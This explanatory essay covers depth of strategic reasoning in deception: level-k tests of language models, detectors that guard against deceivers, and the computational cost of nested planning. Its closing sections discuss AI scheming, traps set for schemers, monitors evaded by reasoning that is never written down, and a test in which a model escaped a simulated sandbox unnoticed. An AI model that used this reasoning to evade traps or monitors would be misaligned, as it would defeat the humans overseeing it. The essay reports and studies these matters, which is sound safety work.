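Repeating the calculation for every level gives the score a player would get on this test by always choosing the action with the highest average earnings. The calculation uses Zhang and Sarkar's published payoffs and noise formula, but they don't make the comparison.

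| Game | Models' accuracy | Accuracy of a player who maximises average earnings |
|---|---|---|
| 11–20 game | 81–91% | 80% |
| All-pay auction | 10–18% | 10% |
| Nash demand | 1–3% | about 0% |
| Ring game | 55–66% | 44% |

The low accuracy in the auction is therefore not evidence of shallow reasoning. An ideal player would miss the accepted answer by one level against almost every opponent, and the models were within one level of it in 78% to 90% of trials. The Nash demand results are harder to interpret, because both good and bad players would score close to zero. In the ring game, the models agreed with the accepted answers more often than an ideal player would, so at least some of the time they must have replied to the opponents' most common move when a safer number would have earned more.

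In the 11–20 game against level-9 opponents, the models asked for 70 in 64 of 80 trials, though the accepted answer was 50. Zhang and Sarkar count this as falling back to level 0. But about three quarters of the opponent's past requests were for 52, so asking for 50 earns about 68 on average, while asking for 70 guarantees 70.

The overshoot against level-0 opponents is open to the same doubt. These opponents' past moves were completely random, but the accepted answers were based on an opponent who always plays the anchor. In the auction, the accepted bid is 1, which earns 0.6 on average against random bids. A bid of 10 looks like an overshoot of nine levels but earns 1.5 on average, more than any other bid. Zhang and Sarkar warn that level 0 means something different in the two versions of the test. Some of the models' extra steps may still have been mistakes, but we can't tell which from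 the level of the action alone.

Zhang and Sarkar also had another language model read the written reasoning. DeepSeek v4 Pro described the opponent as thinking about its own choice in 66% of these trials, and Sonnet did so in 6%. All four models gave the accepted answer more often when they wrote such a description. Sonnet's accuracy, for example, was 40% in those trials and 19% in the rest. Given how the test scores answers, higher accuracy means that the models followed the level-k rule more closely, which doesn't always earn more.

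### Other tests of language models

Earlier tests mostly used versions of Nagel's game. In *K-Level Reasoning* (Zhang, Mao and colleagues, 2024), GPT-4 predicted what each of the other players would choose, then used these predictions to make its own choice. The program could repeat the prediction step to deepen the reasoning. Based on a comparison with the guesses of human groups, the model's estimated depth rose from 0.25 with an ordinary prompt to 1.89 with two rounds of prediction, close to the 1.91 estimated for readers of a financial newspaper who had entered a similar contest. Zhang and Sarkar also cite a study by Kader and Lee in which models trained for reasoning averaged about three levels in two-person guessing games, compared with fewer than two for people.

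In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Teo (2026) tested six sizes of Qwen 2.5 model and concluded instead that each model has a level that depends on its size and the type of game, and that stays the same whatever happens during play. In Nagel's game with p = 2/3, each model's guesses clustered on one or two numbers, while people's guesses spread over several levels. Larger models mostly guessed lower, but the largest guessed 44.4 almost every time.

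The level of that guess depends on the starting point, since it is less than one step down from 50 but exactly two steps down from 100.

Teo's evidence that the level stays fixed comes from a public goods game. Four players each receive 20 tokens per round and choose how many to put into a shared pot. Every token in the pot pays 0.4 tokens to each player. People usually start by giving about half their tokens and then give less over time. In the data Teo used, their contributions fell by about 0.9 tokens per round. The models' contributions stayed flat or rose. Even when told in the prompt that it was the last round, the largest model almost always contributed its usual amount.

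This shows that the models didn't adapt as people do, but it is weak evidence about how deeply they reason. A token in the pot returns only 0.4 to the person who gave it, so a player who cares only about their own earnings should contribute nothing, whatever the others do. Such players at every level from 1 up therefore play the same way, so the game doesn't meet Zhang and Sarkar's condition. Contributions above zero may reflect generosity or imitation rather than shallow reasoning.

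The Qwen 2.5 models were also small and already old when Teo tested them. Teo cites Affonso's benchmark of 25 models, in which stronger models did stop cooperating in the last round, and an experiment by Alekseenko and colleagues, in which leading models guessed about 18 in a contest where people guessed about 37. GPT-5 also adjusted to its opponents within 40 rounds of rock-paper-scissors.

A lower guess isn't always better, however. When people's guesses average 37 in Nagel's game with p = 2/3, the best guess is about 25, so a model's guess of 18 overestimates how deeply they reason.

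### Is a fixed bound a fair description?

A bound of two or three levels is a reasonable guess for how deeply a crowd of people will reason when they first play an unfamiliar game, but it isn't a fixed limit on each person across situations. People reasoned well past it in the Mod game, and larger prizes sometimes move them past it by a level or so. A deceiver who relies on this bound is assuming that the observer has no reason to think harder, which is false if the observer is suspicious.

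The bound is more useful when the observer has little time or has to rely on memory. With three seconds per move and no notes, more than half of the people in Sohail and colleagues' study showed no sign that they could reason at level 3. Under those conditions, it makes little difference to the deceiver whether the observer can't reach that level at all or just not in time.

Language models can usually work through enough steps to match opponents of ordinary human depth. When Zhang and Sarkar's prompt gave the opponent's depth, Qwen and DeepSeek usually answered correctly, Gemma did so until the answer took nine or ten steps, and Sonnet began to stop one step short only above level 4. When models aren't told the opponent's depth, the level they play at varies, and changing the prompt or the game can alter it. Developers have released stronger models since these studies, so any particular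 number is likely to be out of date.

A language model can be easier to predict than a person, though. In the inspection game, Sohail and colleagues found almost no variation between runs of the same model with the same prompt, while people differed widely. A deceiver who has worked out how one copy of a model reasons therefore knows a good deal about how the other copies will reason, until someone changes the prompt or replaces the model.

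## Can a shallow observer protect itself without reasoning deeper?

A deceiver exploits a shallow observer by predicting what the observer will do. The observer can become harder to predict by reasoning more deeply, or simply by choosing at random.

### Moves that depth can't exploit

Suppose a player in rock-paper-scissors picks each move one time in three. Any move by the opponent then wins a third of the time, loses a third of the time and ties a third of the time. With 1 point for a win and −1 for a loss, the opponent's expected payoff is

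(1/3 × 1) + (1/3 × −1) + (1/3 × 0) = 0.

The sum is the same for rock, paper and scissors, so the opponent can't improve it by choosing differently. An opponent who reasons fifty levels deep earns zero on average, and so does one who always plays rock. The random player is using a minimax strategy, which makes the opponent's depth irrelevant. The player can find this strategy from the table of payoffs alone, without modeling anyone's reasoning.

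The right mixture depends on the game. In the D-Day game, a German commander could ignore every message and use the equilibrium mixture, defending Calais 60% of the time. Some games require no randomness. In the fruit game, a seller who always charges 5 for each fruit earns 5, however cunning the buyer is.

A player who stays safe by playing randomly can't exploit anyone else. Against a level-1 opponent who always plays paper, the random player still averages zero, while scissors would win every round. In the coin game, if 80% of senders tell the truth, a receiver who believed them would be right 80% of the time instead of half. Random play protects an observer who can't tell which prediction to trust.

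The choices also have to be properly random. Someone who plays paper 40% of the time and the other two moves 30% each loses an average of 0.1 points per round to an opponent who notices and plays scissors.

Devaine and colleagues added players who used each game's equilibrium strategy to their simulated populations, which in hide-and-seek means picking a box at random. No other type did better than these players on average, but they never held a stable place in the population, whatever the share of cooperative encounters or the number of rounds. The theory-of-mind agents did better when they met each other. That advantage must come from the coordination game, because hide-and-seek is zero-sum.

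With hardly more thought, an observer can copy the opponent's last move if the opponent earned more, and otherwise repeat its own. *Unbeatable imitation* (Duersch, Oechssler and Schipper, 2012) shows that in many two-player games hardly any strategy can beat this rule. Suppose two players have 20 tokens each per round, and every token put in a shared pot pays 0.6 to each player. If the copier puts in everything and the opponent nothing, the copier gets 12 and the opponent 32. From the next round on, the copier keeps its tokens too, so the opponent's lead never grows beyond 20, however deeply the opponent reasons.

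The exception is any game with the circular structure of rock-paper-scissors, where an opponent can win every round by playing paper against the copier's rock, then scissors against the copied paper, then rock against the copied scissors. The theorem also covers only games where both players have the same options and payoffs. In the coin game the players have different roles, so the receiver has no winning move to copy.

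### Noticing a deception without understanding it

A minimax player doesn't try to predict its opponent, but an observer could rely on its predictions until they fail. Alon, Barnby and colleagues built agents that do this in *Mitigating Deception in a Cognitive Hierarchy with Off-Policy Counterfactual Anomaly Detection* (2024) and extended the work in *ℵ-IPOMDP* (2026). An IPOMDP, or interactive partially observable Markov decision process, is a mathematical model of an agent that assigns probabilities to what others want and believe. The Hebrew letter aleph (ℵ) stands for the opponents the agent has no model of.

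In this framework, a level-k observer considers only opponents at level k−1, and it can't add a deeper one to the list. A level-(k+1) deceiver simulates the whole observer, so to model that deceiver, the observer would have to contain a complete model of itself. That model would have to include the observer's new model of the deceiver, which would contain the observer again, and so on without end. An observer with a finite number of levels therefore attributes the deceiver's behaviour to whichever simpler type fits best.

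Alon and colleagues show what this leads to in a repeated ultimatum game. In each of 12 rounds, a sender gets 1 unit of money and offers the receiver a share, in steps of a tenth. If the receiver accepts, they split the money that way, and otherwise both get nothing. The receiver is at level 1 and knows of three types of level-0 sender. One makes random offers. Of the other two, one insists on keeping at least 0.1 and the other at least 0.5. Both start with offers near zero and offer more after a rejection. So the receiver holds out for more from these two, but accepts anything from a random sender, because rejecting its offers doesn't affect later ones.

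A level-2 sender exploits this by opening with a fairly high offer. A level-0 sender with a minimum would rarely do that, so the receiver concludes that the offers are random. The sender then cuts its offers sharply, and the receiver keeps accepting because a random sender is as likely to offer 0.1 as 0.8. In the simulations, the sender kept 40% to 70% more than the receiver expected, depending on the sender's own minimum.

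### The two checks and the threat

The receiver can't work out what this sender is doing, but it can notice that the sender doesn't behave like any type it knows. After each round, Alon and colleagues' detector runs two checks on every known type.

The *pattern check* compares the sender's offers with 200 simulated sequences from that type. It compresses each sequence with gzip, a file-compression program. Repetitive sequences shrink more, so a sender who keeps offering 0.1 stands out from one who makes random offers. The *earnings check* compares what the receiver has earned so far with what it would have earned in the simulated games.

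If a type fails either check, the receiver rules it out for the rest of the game. When no type is left, the receiver concludes that it has no model of this opponent and rejects every offer from then on. Game theorists call this permanent retaliation a *grim trigger*.

Suppose a deceiver offers 0.8 once and then 0.1 five times, so the receiver earns 1.3 over six rounds. A random sender would have given it about 3.0 on average, and between 2.0 and 4.0 roughly four times out of five. If the detector rejects the most extreme tenth of totals at each end, it rejects this sender.

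If the sender would have kept offering 0.1, the receiver's retaliation over the last six rounds loses the receiver 0.6 and the sender 5.4. The threat is credible because the receiver follows its rule automatically and doesn't reconsider. It deters the sender because the sender can simulate the receiver and foresee the retaliation. A sender too shallow to foresee it would not be deterred and would trigger the retaliation.

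Two settings control how strict the detector is. One is the share of simulated earnings it rejects at each end, and the other is the equivalent for the pattern check. With the earnings setting at 0.3 and the pattern setting at 0.1, the ratio of the sender's total earnings to the receiver's fell by more than 40%. The deceiver still posed as a random sender, but it had to vary its offers and make more generous ones.

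Without the detector, the receiver earned about 0.1 per round from a deceiver. Against the deceiver with the lower minimum, most settings improved on this, and the best doubled it. The deceiver with the higher minimum couldn't disguise itself convincingly and still earn that minimum, so it usually triggered retaliation early. The receiver then earned less than 0.1 per round, though the deceiver lost a lot too. Against this deceiver, the detector raised the receiver's earnings only when both settings were 0.1. Deterrence benefits the observer only if the deceiver can still make an acceptable profit by behaving better.

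### Protecting a deceiver from a deeper one

The other experiment is a zero-sum game with two possible payoff tables. One table, picked at random, applies for all 12 rounds. The row player, who knows which table it is, chooses Top or Bottom, and the column player, who doesn't, chooses Left, Middle or Right. The numbers in the tables are what the column player pays the row player. Each player sees the other's moves, but neither sees any payoffs until the end.

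| Table and row | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table 1, Top | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Table 1, Bottom | 4 | 0 | −2 |
| Table 2, Top | 0 | 4 | −2 |
| Table 2, Bottom | 0 | 4 | 2 |

A level-0 row player expects the column player to choose at random, so it plays Top under table 1 and Bottom under table 2. A level-1 column player infers the table from the row and picks the column where it loses nothing, which is Middle under table 1 and Left under table 2.

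A level-2 row player uses that inference. Under table 1 it opens with Bottom, the column player concludes that table 2 is in force and picks Left, and the row player wins 4. In the simulations, the row player outscored the column player by an average of 7 points per round.

A level-3 column player recognizes the bluff and answers Bottom with Right, which wins 2. The level-2 row player has no model of such an opponent, so it attributes the unexpected moves to chance and keeps losing.

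The row player can't see its earnings, but with the detector it notices from the pattern of moves that no level-1 column player would act like this. It then switches to the row with the better worst case. Under table 1 that row is Top, which an honest level-0 player would also choose. The level-3 column player's best response is Middle, and both players earn zero. Here the detector removes the deeper player's whole advantage, even though the shallower player still doesn't know how it was losing.

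### False alarms and good disguises

The detector can also lead the receiver to punish innocent opponents. An earnings setting of 0.1 rules out roughly the most extreme 20% of totals that a genuine random sender could produce, and a setting of 0.3 rules out about 60%. The detector repeats the check every round and never readmits a type, so the risk of a false alarm grows as the game goes on. Alon and colleagues found that the chance of a false alarm against a random sender stayed below one half with both settings at 0.1, but was close to certain with strict settings. Even a loose detector lowered the receiver's average earnings against a random sender to about 0.4 per round, compared with the expected 0.5.

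A false alarm can have other causes, such as a careless move, a wrong assumption about how simple opponents behave, or an opponent who reasons less deeply than the observer assumes. The earnings check has an upper limit as well as a lower one, so a surprisingly generous partner can also set it off. Alon and colleagues suggest that an overactive detector might help explain paranoia, since it produces suspicion without excessively deep reasoning about others. They propose replacing the yes-or-no verdict with a degree of confidence, which would allow a milder response.

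The deceivers in these simulations knew how the detector worked and planned around it. Alon and colleagues argue that such a deceiver must still drop its disguise at some point, because otherwise it would gain nothing. This is true in the ultimatum game, where a perfect imitation of a random sender gives away half the money on average, so a deceiver earns less as its disguise improves.

In the game with two tables, however, a player can disguise itself perfectly without giving up any payoff. Under table 1, a row player who plays Bottom in every round looks exactly like an honest player under table 2, and also wins 4 each time the column player picks Left. The column player sees no payoffs until the end, so neither check would reveal anything. How much the detector helps therefore depends on whether the observer can see its own losses and on how much payoff the other player must give up to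 maintain the disguise.

When the detector helps, it reduces how much a deceiver can gain by reasoning deeper than the observer, but it doesn't increase the depth the deceiver needs. A level-2 sender can still fool a level-1 receiver if it can also simulate the detector. An observer with unused capacity could instead respond to the alarm by reasoning one level deeper. The deceiver would then need another level too, and Alon and colleagues warn that this could become a resource-intensive arms race.

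### Appearing shallower than one is

An observer that can reason more deeply than it has needed to so far can also mislead the deceiver about its level. Economists have studied a similar idea called *strategic teaching*, which means choosing moves to influence what others will expect later.

Teaching works on opponents who learn by a simple rule. In fictitious play, which *Independent Learning in Stochastic Games* (2021) describes, a player assumes that the opponent draws moves from fixed probabilities. The player estimates these probabilities from the opponent's past moves and plays the best response to them. The assumption is wrong if the opponent is adapting too, and an opponent who knows the rule can exploit the mistake.

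In the stag hunt, with a shared stag worth 4 and a hare worth 3, a learner of this kind hunts the stag only when it thinks the chance that its partner will too is above 75%. A partner who has hunted hares five times would have to hunt the stag alone 16 times to raise that estimate above 75%, giving up 3 each time, or 48 in total. The partner then gains 1 per round from sharing the stag, so it needs another 48 rounds to break even.

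People seem to teach this way. *Sophisticated experience-weighted attraction learning and strategic teaching in repeated games* (Camerer, Ho and Chong, 2002) models players as a mixture of simple learners and sophisticated players who anticipate how the others learn. This model described and predicted behaviour better than one with simple learners alone. *Strategic Teaching and Learning in Games* (2015) cites an experiment by Kyle Hyndman and colleagues in which some subjects taught their opponents to reach an equilibrium. *A learning-based model of repeated games with incomplete information* (Chong, Camerer and Ho) applies the idea to a long-term player who teaches a series of short-term opponents to improve later payoffs.

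These studies cover teaching others what one will do, not how deeply one thinks. But a deceiver who estimates the observer's level from past moves can learn the wrong level in the same way.

Suppose the coin game has nine rounds worth 1 each and a tenth worth 20. A level-2 receiver, who could invert the messages, pretends to be a level-1 receiver by acting as if it believes them. The sender lies and wins the first nine rounds. If the sender lies again in the tenth, the receiver inverts the message and wins 20. Guessing at random throughout would have earned the receiver 14.5 on average. But if the sender recognises the pretence and tells the truth in the last round, the receiver ends up with nothing. Pretending is therefore better than guessing only if the receiver is more than 72.5% sure that the sender will lie in the last round. If all ten rounds were worth 1, pretending would earn the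 receiver at most 1, while guessing would earn 5 on average.

This defence means the deceiver must reason more deeply to succeed. A level-2 sender is suited to the kind of receiver it appears to face, but beating the actual receiver takes a level-3 sender, who would tell the truth in the last round. Watching for longer doesn't help the sender, because a receiver who only pretends to believe makes exactly the same moves as a real believer until the last round.

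A receiver who is really at level 1 can't use this trick, because it has no deeper reasoning to hide, but it can benefit when other receivers do. When pretenders are rare among the receivers who seem trusting, the sender does best to lie in the last round, and the real believers lose. Once more than half are pretenders, the sender does better to tell the truth in that round, and a receiver who believes every message wins the 20 without reasoning about the sender.

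## How much computation does a deceiver save when the observer is shallow?

A deceiver facing a level-1 observer can stop at level 2. How much computation this saves depends on what each level involves. In the games so far, a level usually took one calculation, so five levels could take only five. The number of calculations grows much faster when the deceiver isn't sure what the observer wants or has seen, because each possibility needs its own calculation.

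### Counting the planning problems

*A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (2011), which sets out the IPOMDP models that Alon and colleagues use, uses a game to illustrate the problem. Two players face two doors, and a tiger is behind one of them. A player loses 100 points for opening the tiger's door, gains 10 for opening the other, and loses 1 for listening. A player who listens hears the growl from the correct side 85% of the time.

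After one growl from the left, opening the right-hand door would lose 6.5 points on average. A second growl from the left raises the chance that the tiger is there to 97%, and opening the right-hand door then gains 6.7 points on average. A player therefore has to plan for every sequence of sounds they might hear. Computer scientists call a planning problem in which the planner can't see everything that matters a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP.

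The second player makes planning harder because whenever either player opens a door, the tiger moves to a random side and earlier growls no longer help locate it. A creak signals that a door has been opened, but creaks are only 90% reliable. Each player therefore has to predict when the other will open a door, which depends on what the other has heard and perhaps on what the other expects them to do.

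Suppose a player considers M possible models of the other player, each of which contains M models of the first player, and so on. At depth k, the player may have to solve about M^k planning problems. With M = 5, that is 25 problems at depth 2 and 3,125 at depth 5, so stopping at depth 2 instead of depth 5 cuts the number of problems by a factor of 125.

| Models at each level | Depth 2 | Depth 5 |
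|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 32 |
| 5 | 25 | 3,125 |
| 60 | 3,600 | 778 million |

A deceiver who considers 60 kinds of shallow observer has more problems to solve than one who considers five kinds of deep observer.

The amount of computation also depends on how many rounds the deception lasts, so fooling a naive person for months may take more planning than bluffing an expert once. If the deceiver has two possible moves in each round and the observer has two possible reactions, each round can go four ways. A planner who checks every sequence has 64 to check for three rounds and about a million for ten. With five models at each level, a ten-round deception at depth 2 takes about 26 million checks, while a three-round deception at depth 5 takes 200,000.

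The formula M^k assumes that every model contains its own separate list of models. If all the models at one level share the same five models below them, a program can solve each shared model once and reuse the answer, so five levels take only 25 calculations. This shortcut fails when the models represent agents who have seen different things and therefore hold different beliefs.

A deceiver can also save work by considering only a random sample of the possible models. *Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs* (2014) shows that this greatly reduces the number of problems to solve, although the number still grows exponentially with depth. With R other agents and a sample of N at each level, the upper limit at depth k is about (R × N)^k. For samples of five, going from one observer to four raises the limit from 25 to 400 at depth 2, and from 3,125 to 3.2 million at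 depth 5.

The deceiver gets the full saving only if it can rule out deep observers. Suppose four of the five candidate observers are shallow and the deceiver must solve five problems for each, while the fifth requires all five levels and 625 problems. The deep candidate then accounts for 97% of the work. A resource-rational deceiver might ignore that candidate if it was unlikely and a mistake wouldn't matter much.

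### What the hardness results mean

Finding the best plan for a POMDP with a fixed number of rounds is *PSPACE-hard*. This means it is at least as hard as any problem a computer can solve using memory that grows only polynomially with the problem's size, for example as its square or cube. No known method solves all such problems in polynomial time. If the rounds never end, the problem is undecidable, meaning no program can answer correctly in every case.

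*A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* notes that nested planning inherits the difficulty of ordinary POMDPs because it contains them. A planner faces this difficulty even when there is no other agent. A shallow observer reduces the number of planning problems the deceiver has to solve, but each one may be as hard as before.

These results describe how hard it is to find the best possible plan in the worst case. A deceiver only needs a lie that works, which may be much easier to find. Stenseke (2023), in *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics*, illustrates the difference with a salad bar of 30 ingredients, any combination of which might taste surprisingly good or bad. Finding the best salad means considering more than a billion combinations, which takes 34 years at one per second. Someone who takes every ingredient they like has to consider only 30 ingredients,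 though some of the ones they take may clash.

Some planning problems are also easier than others. *On the Complexity Gap Between POMDPs and Multi-Environment POMDPs* (2026) compares several kinds with a fixed number of rounds:

| What the planner sees | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| The whole situation at all times | solvable in polynomial time |
| Nothing | NP-complete |
| The whole situation at random moments, nothing in between | NP-complete |
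| The whole situation half the time, hints in between | PSPACE-hard |

A computer can check a proposed answer to an NP-complete problem in polynomial time, but no known method finds one that fast in every case. Hints make planning harder because the planner has to prepare a response to each one. A deceiver usually gets hints about what the observer believes from questions, pauses and facial expressions.

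A deceiver who faces only a few predictable observers has an easier task. *Deterministic POMDPs Revisited* (2012) considers problems in which the result of every action is predictable and the planner is unsure only of the starting state. For each possible start, the planner either knows what the current state would be or has ruled that start out. With 20 states and two possible starts, the planner has at most 21², or 441, combinations to plan for, however long the deception lasts. With six possible starts, the maximum is about 86 million.

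Even when the rounds never end, a planner may be able to get close to the best result. Suppose payoffs are at most 10 and each round counts for 90% as much as the one before. Then 66 passes of the calculation are enough to get within 0.1 of the best possible value, according to the formula in *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings*. Each pass may still take a lot of computation.

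### Deceiving by habit

A deceiver doesn't have to do this planning each time. Alon and colleagues distinguish *model-based* deception, which works through the observer's inferences, from *model-free* deception, which an agent learns by trial and error. They say that most research on deception in AI concerns the model-free kind. Their examples include Cicero, Meta's program for the negotiation game Diplomacy, which could withhold information strategically without an explicit model of its opponents, and AlphaGo, which learned ruses by playing against itself.

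In the fruit game, a habit can replace recursion. The level-2 buyer takes the nearby fruit because she has simulated the seller's reasoning. A buyer who had often overpaid after revealing her tastes could learn to do the same without knowing why it worked. She would only have to check which fruit was closer, and the level-1 seller would draw the same false conclusion about her tastes.

Albrecht and Stone describe methods between the two, in which agents recognise what class of opponent they face and then choose a strategy prepared for that class. A sender in the coin game could use two ready-made rules, lying to receivers who seem trusting and telling the truth to those who seem suspicious.

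A deceiver who relies on a habit does most of the computation earlier, in training. Suppose working through the observer's reasoning takes 25 units of computation each time, following a habit takes 1, and learning the habit takes a million. The habit then saves computation overall only after about 42,000 deceptions. Learning it could make sense for a program that talks to millions of people, but not for a spy preparing for one interrogation.

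The learner also needs feedback on what worked and practice against observers like the ones it will meet. If it has learned to lie to trusting receivers, it will keep lying when a receiver starts to invert its messages, at least until enough losses change the habit. A model-based deceiver can work out a new reply as soon as it notices the change. Alon and colleagues add that model-free systems are sometimes easy to trick.

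Building an explicit model of the observer also takes computation. Albrecht and Stone point out that even when an opponent behaves like a simple machine with a limited number of internal states, inferring that machine from its behaviour is an NP-complete problem.

### Does extra thinking make scheming unlikely?

Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, asks whether an AI might pretend to have the aims its developers want so that it performs well in training and can gain power later. He calls this *scheming* and puts its probability at about 25% for a goal-directed model somewhat better than humans and trained with standard methods.

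One argument against expecting models to scheme is that scheming takes extra thought. Training adjusts a model towards whatever scores well, and a schemer uses some of its computation for things that don't help with the task. It has to work out that doing well in training serves its goal, and keep checking whether it is time to escape or take over. It may also sabotage its developers' work in the meantime, and then it has to hide the sabotage.

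Carlsmith roughly estimates how much computation a model uses to decide to play along. If the model can perform 10,000 steps in a row on each input and needs ten of them for this decision, scheming uses 0.1% of the computation that could have gone into the task.

A schemer can have a very simple goal, because almost any long-term goal gives it a reason to behave as its trainers want. A goal such as honesty may take more of the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Carlsmith supposes that a model with a trillion parameters uses 1% of them to store 10,000 such concepts, or a million parameters each. A simpler goal would then save at most 0.0001% of the model's parameters.

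The share of computation lost to the extra reasoning is a thousand times the share of parameters saved by the simpler goal, and Carlsmith thinks the loss probably outweighs the saving. But these are percentages of two different resources, and nobody knows how much each matters to training. Carlsmith calls the calculation hazy and says both effects could easily be too small to matter.

One reply to the speed argument, which Carlsmith credits to the AI researcher Evan Hubinger, is that a model with some form of memory wouldn't have to decide to play along every time. It could store the conclusion "do well in training" and act on it. The schemer would then run the risk that training might keep the stored conclusion but remove the goal that led to it, leaving an AI that behaves well without any hidden plan. Another reply is that a model might do the extra reasoning in parallel with its task and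 lose little or no time.

Hubinger also doubts that developers can do much to make training favour fast reasoning. Larger models can do more computation, which leaves room for simple but slow methods, and developers keep building larger models.

### What a shallow overseer changes

Against an observer who takes good behaviour at face value, the deceiver needs only a short chain of thought: "They will think I have good aims, so they won't change me." Whether an observer who reasons more deeply would slow the deceiver much depends on how many possibilities the deceiver has to consider.

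Suppose each planning problem takes ten of the 10,000 steps in Carlsmith's example. With one model at each level, depth 2 uses 0.2% of the steps and depth 5 uses 0.5%, so the overseer's depth hardly matters. With five models at each level, depth 2 uses 250 steps, or 2.5%. Depth 5 would need 31,250 steps, more than three times as many as the deceiver has, unless the deceiver could do many of them in parallel or had learned a shortcut.

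Current models spend some of their reasoning on possible observers. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being tested in 96% of runs in one pre-release evaluation. This shows that the model reasoned about an observer, but doesn't prove deception.

A shallow overseer can still make scheming difficult by setting traps, such as fake chances to escape. In an invented example, 99 out of 100 apparent chances are traps, and the schemer recognises every real chance and 95% of the traps. About five traps will look real for every real chance, so a schemer who acts on what looks like a real chance gets caught about five times out of six. To reduce that risk to 10%, it would have to recognise about 99.9% of the traps. The schemer's main problem may therefore be a lack of reliable evidence, and reasoning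 more levels deep won't help if the traps look exactly like real chances.

Carlsmith compares this to planning a coup in a surveillance state where the police constantly try to trick people into revealing themselves and control much of what they see. A schemer can store the decision to play along, but it may have to check for traps repeatedly. If it checks too much, it does its work less well and training may penalise it. Waiting too long gives humans more time to find out how to control it, perhaps with its help.

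Sabotage takes additional reasoning. A spy on the Manhattan Project who only pretended to be loyal could behave exactly like a loyal employee, but one who sabotaged the work also had to avoid discovery and explain what went wrong. This takes less reasoning when the overseer is easy to fool, as in Carlsmith's example of an adult playing a game of deception with children.

Wagner and colleagues note that language models don't have the same energy limits as people, so what tires a human liar may not hinder an AI much.

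### Many overseers who keep improving

An AI developer is not a single observer with a fixed way of checking. For example, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) checked Anthropic's own assessment of its models on behalf of METR, an outside evaluator. However, they relied only on Anthropic's internal report, so they checked the company's reasoning more than they observed its models. Anthropic could also have vetoed the review, though it made no redactions.

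Overseers can also re-examine old transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases in which its Claude models had broken into outside systems during tests. The first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, found three incidents but missed some transcripts. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review 9.2 million of them, but found no other cases as serious. The search was for break-ins rather than scheming, but a schemer's behaviour would also have to look innocent to later observers whose methods it may not be able to predict.

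Overseers also change their methods after failures. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after AI agents acted against real people during one of its tests. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that AISI then tightened internet access, began monitoring tests in real time and reconsidered how it designs them.

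These changes add observers, possible checks and time during which the deception has to hold, without requiring an overseer to reason more deeply about what the AI thinks. They increase the number of models at each level and the number of rounds in the earlier count, so even a depth-2 deception can require a lot of computation.

Carlsmith suggests making deception even harder by giving models less time and computation, setting better traps, or making them plan in writing that humans can read. But such restrictions can also make a model less useful, so developers can only use them so much.

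Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, find that many of the properties that make AI systems easy to monitor are weakening, some faster than they had expected. According to a Chinese news report on the same research, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing down any working. The previous best was about six minutes. Requiring a model to write out its plans reveals less if it can do more of its reasoning without writing.

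In another test, researchers asked models to escape from a simulated computer environment while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the least protected environment, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without raising an alarm in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of runs. The researchers had turned off its safeguards and told it to escape, so the test measured ability rather than any wish to deceive. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions.
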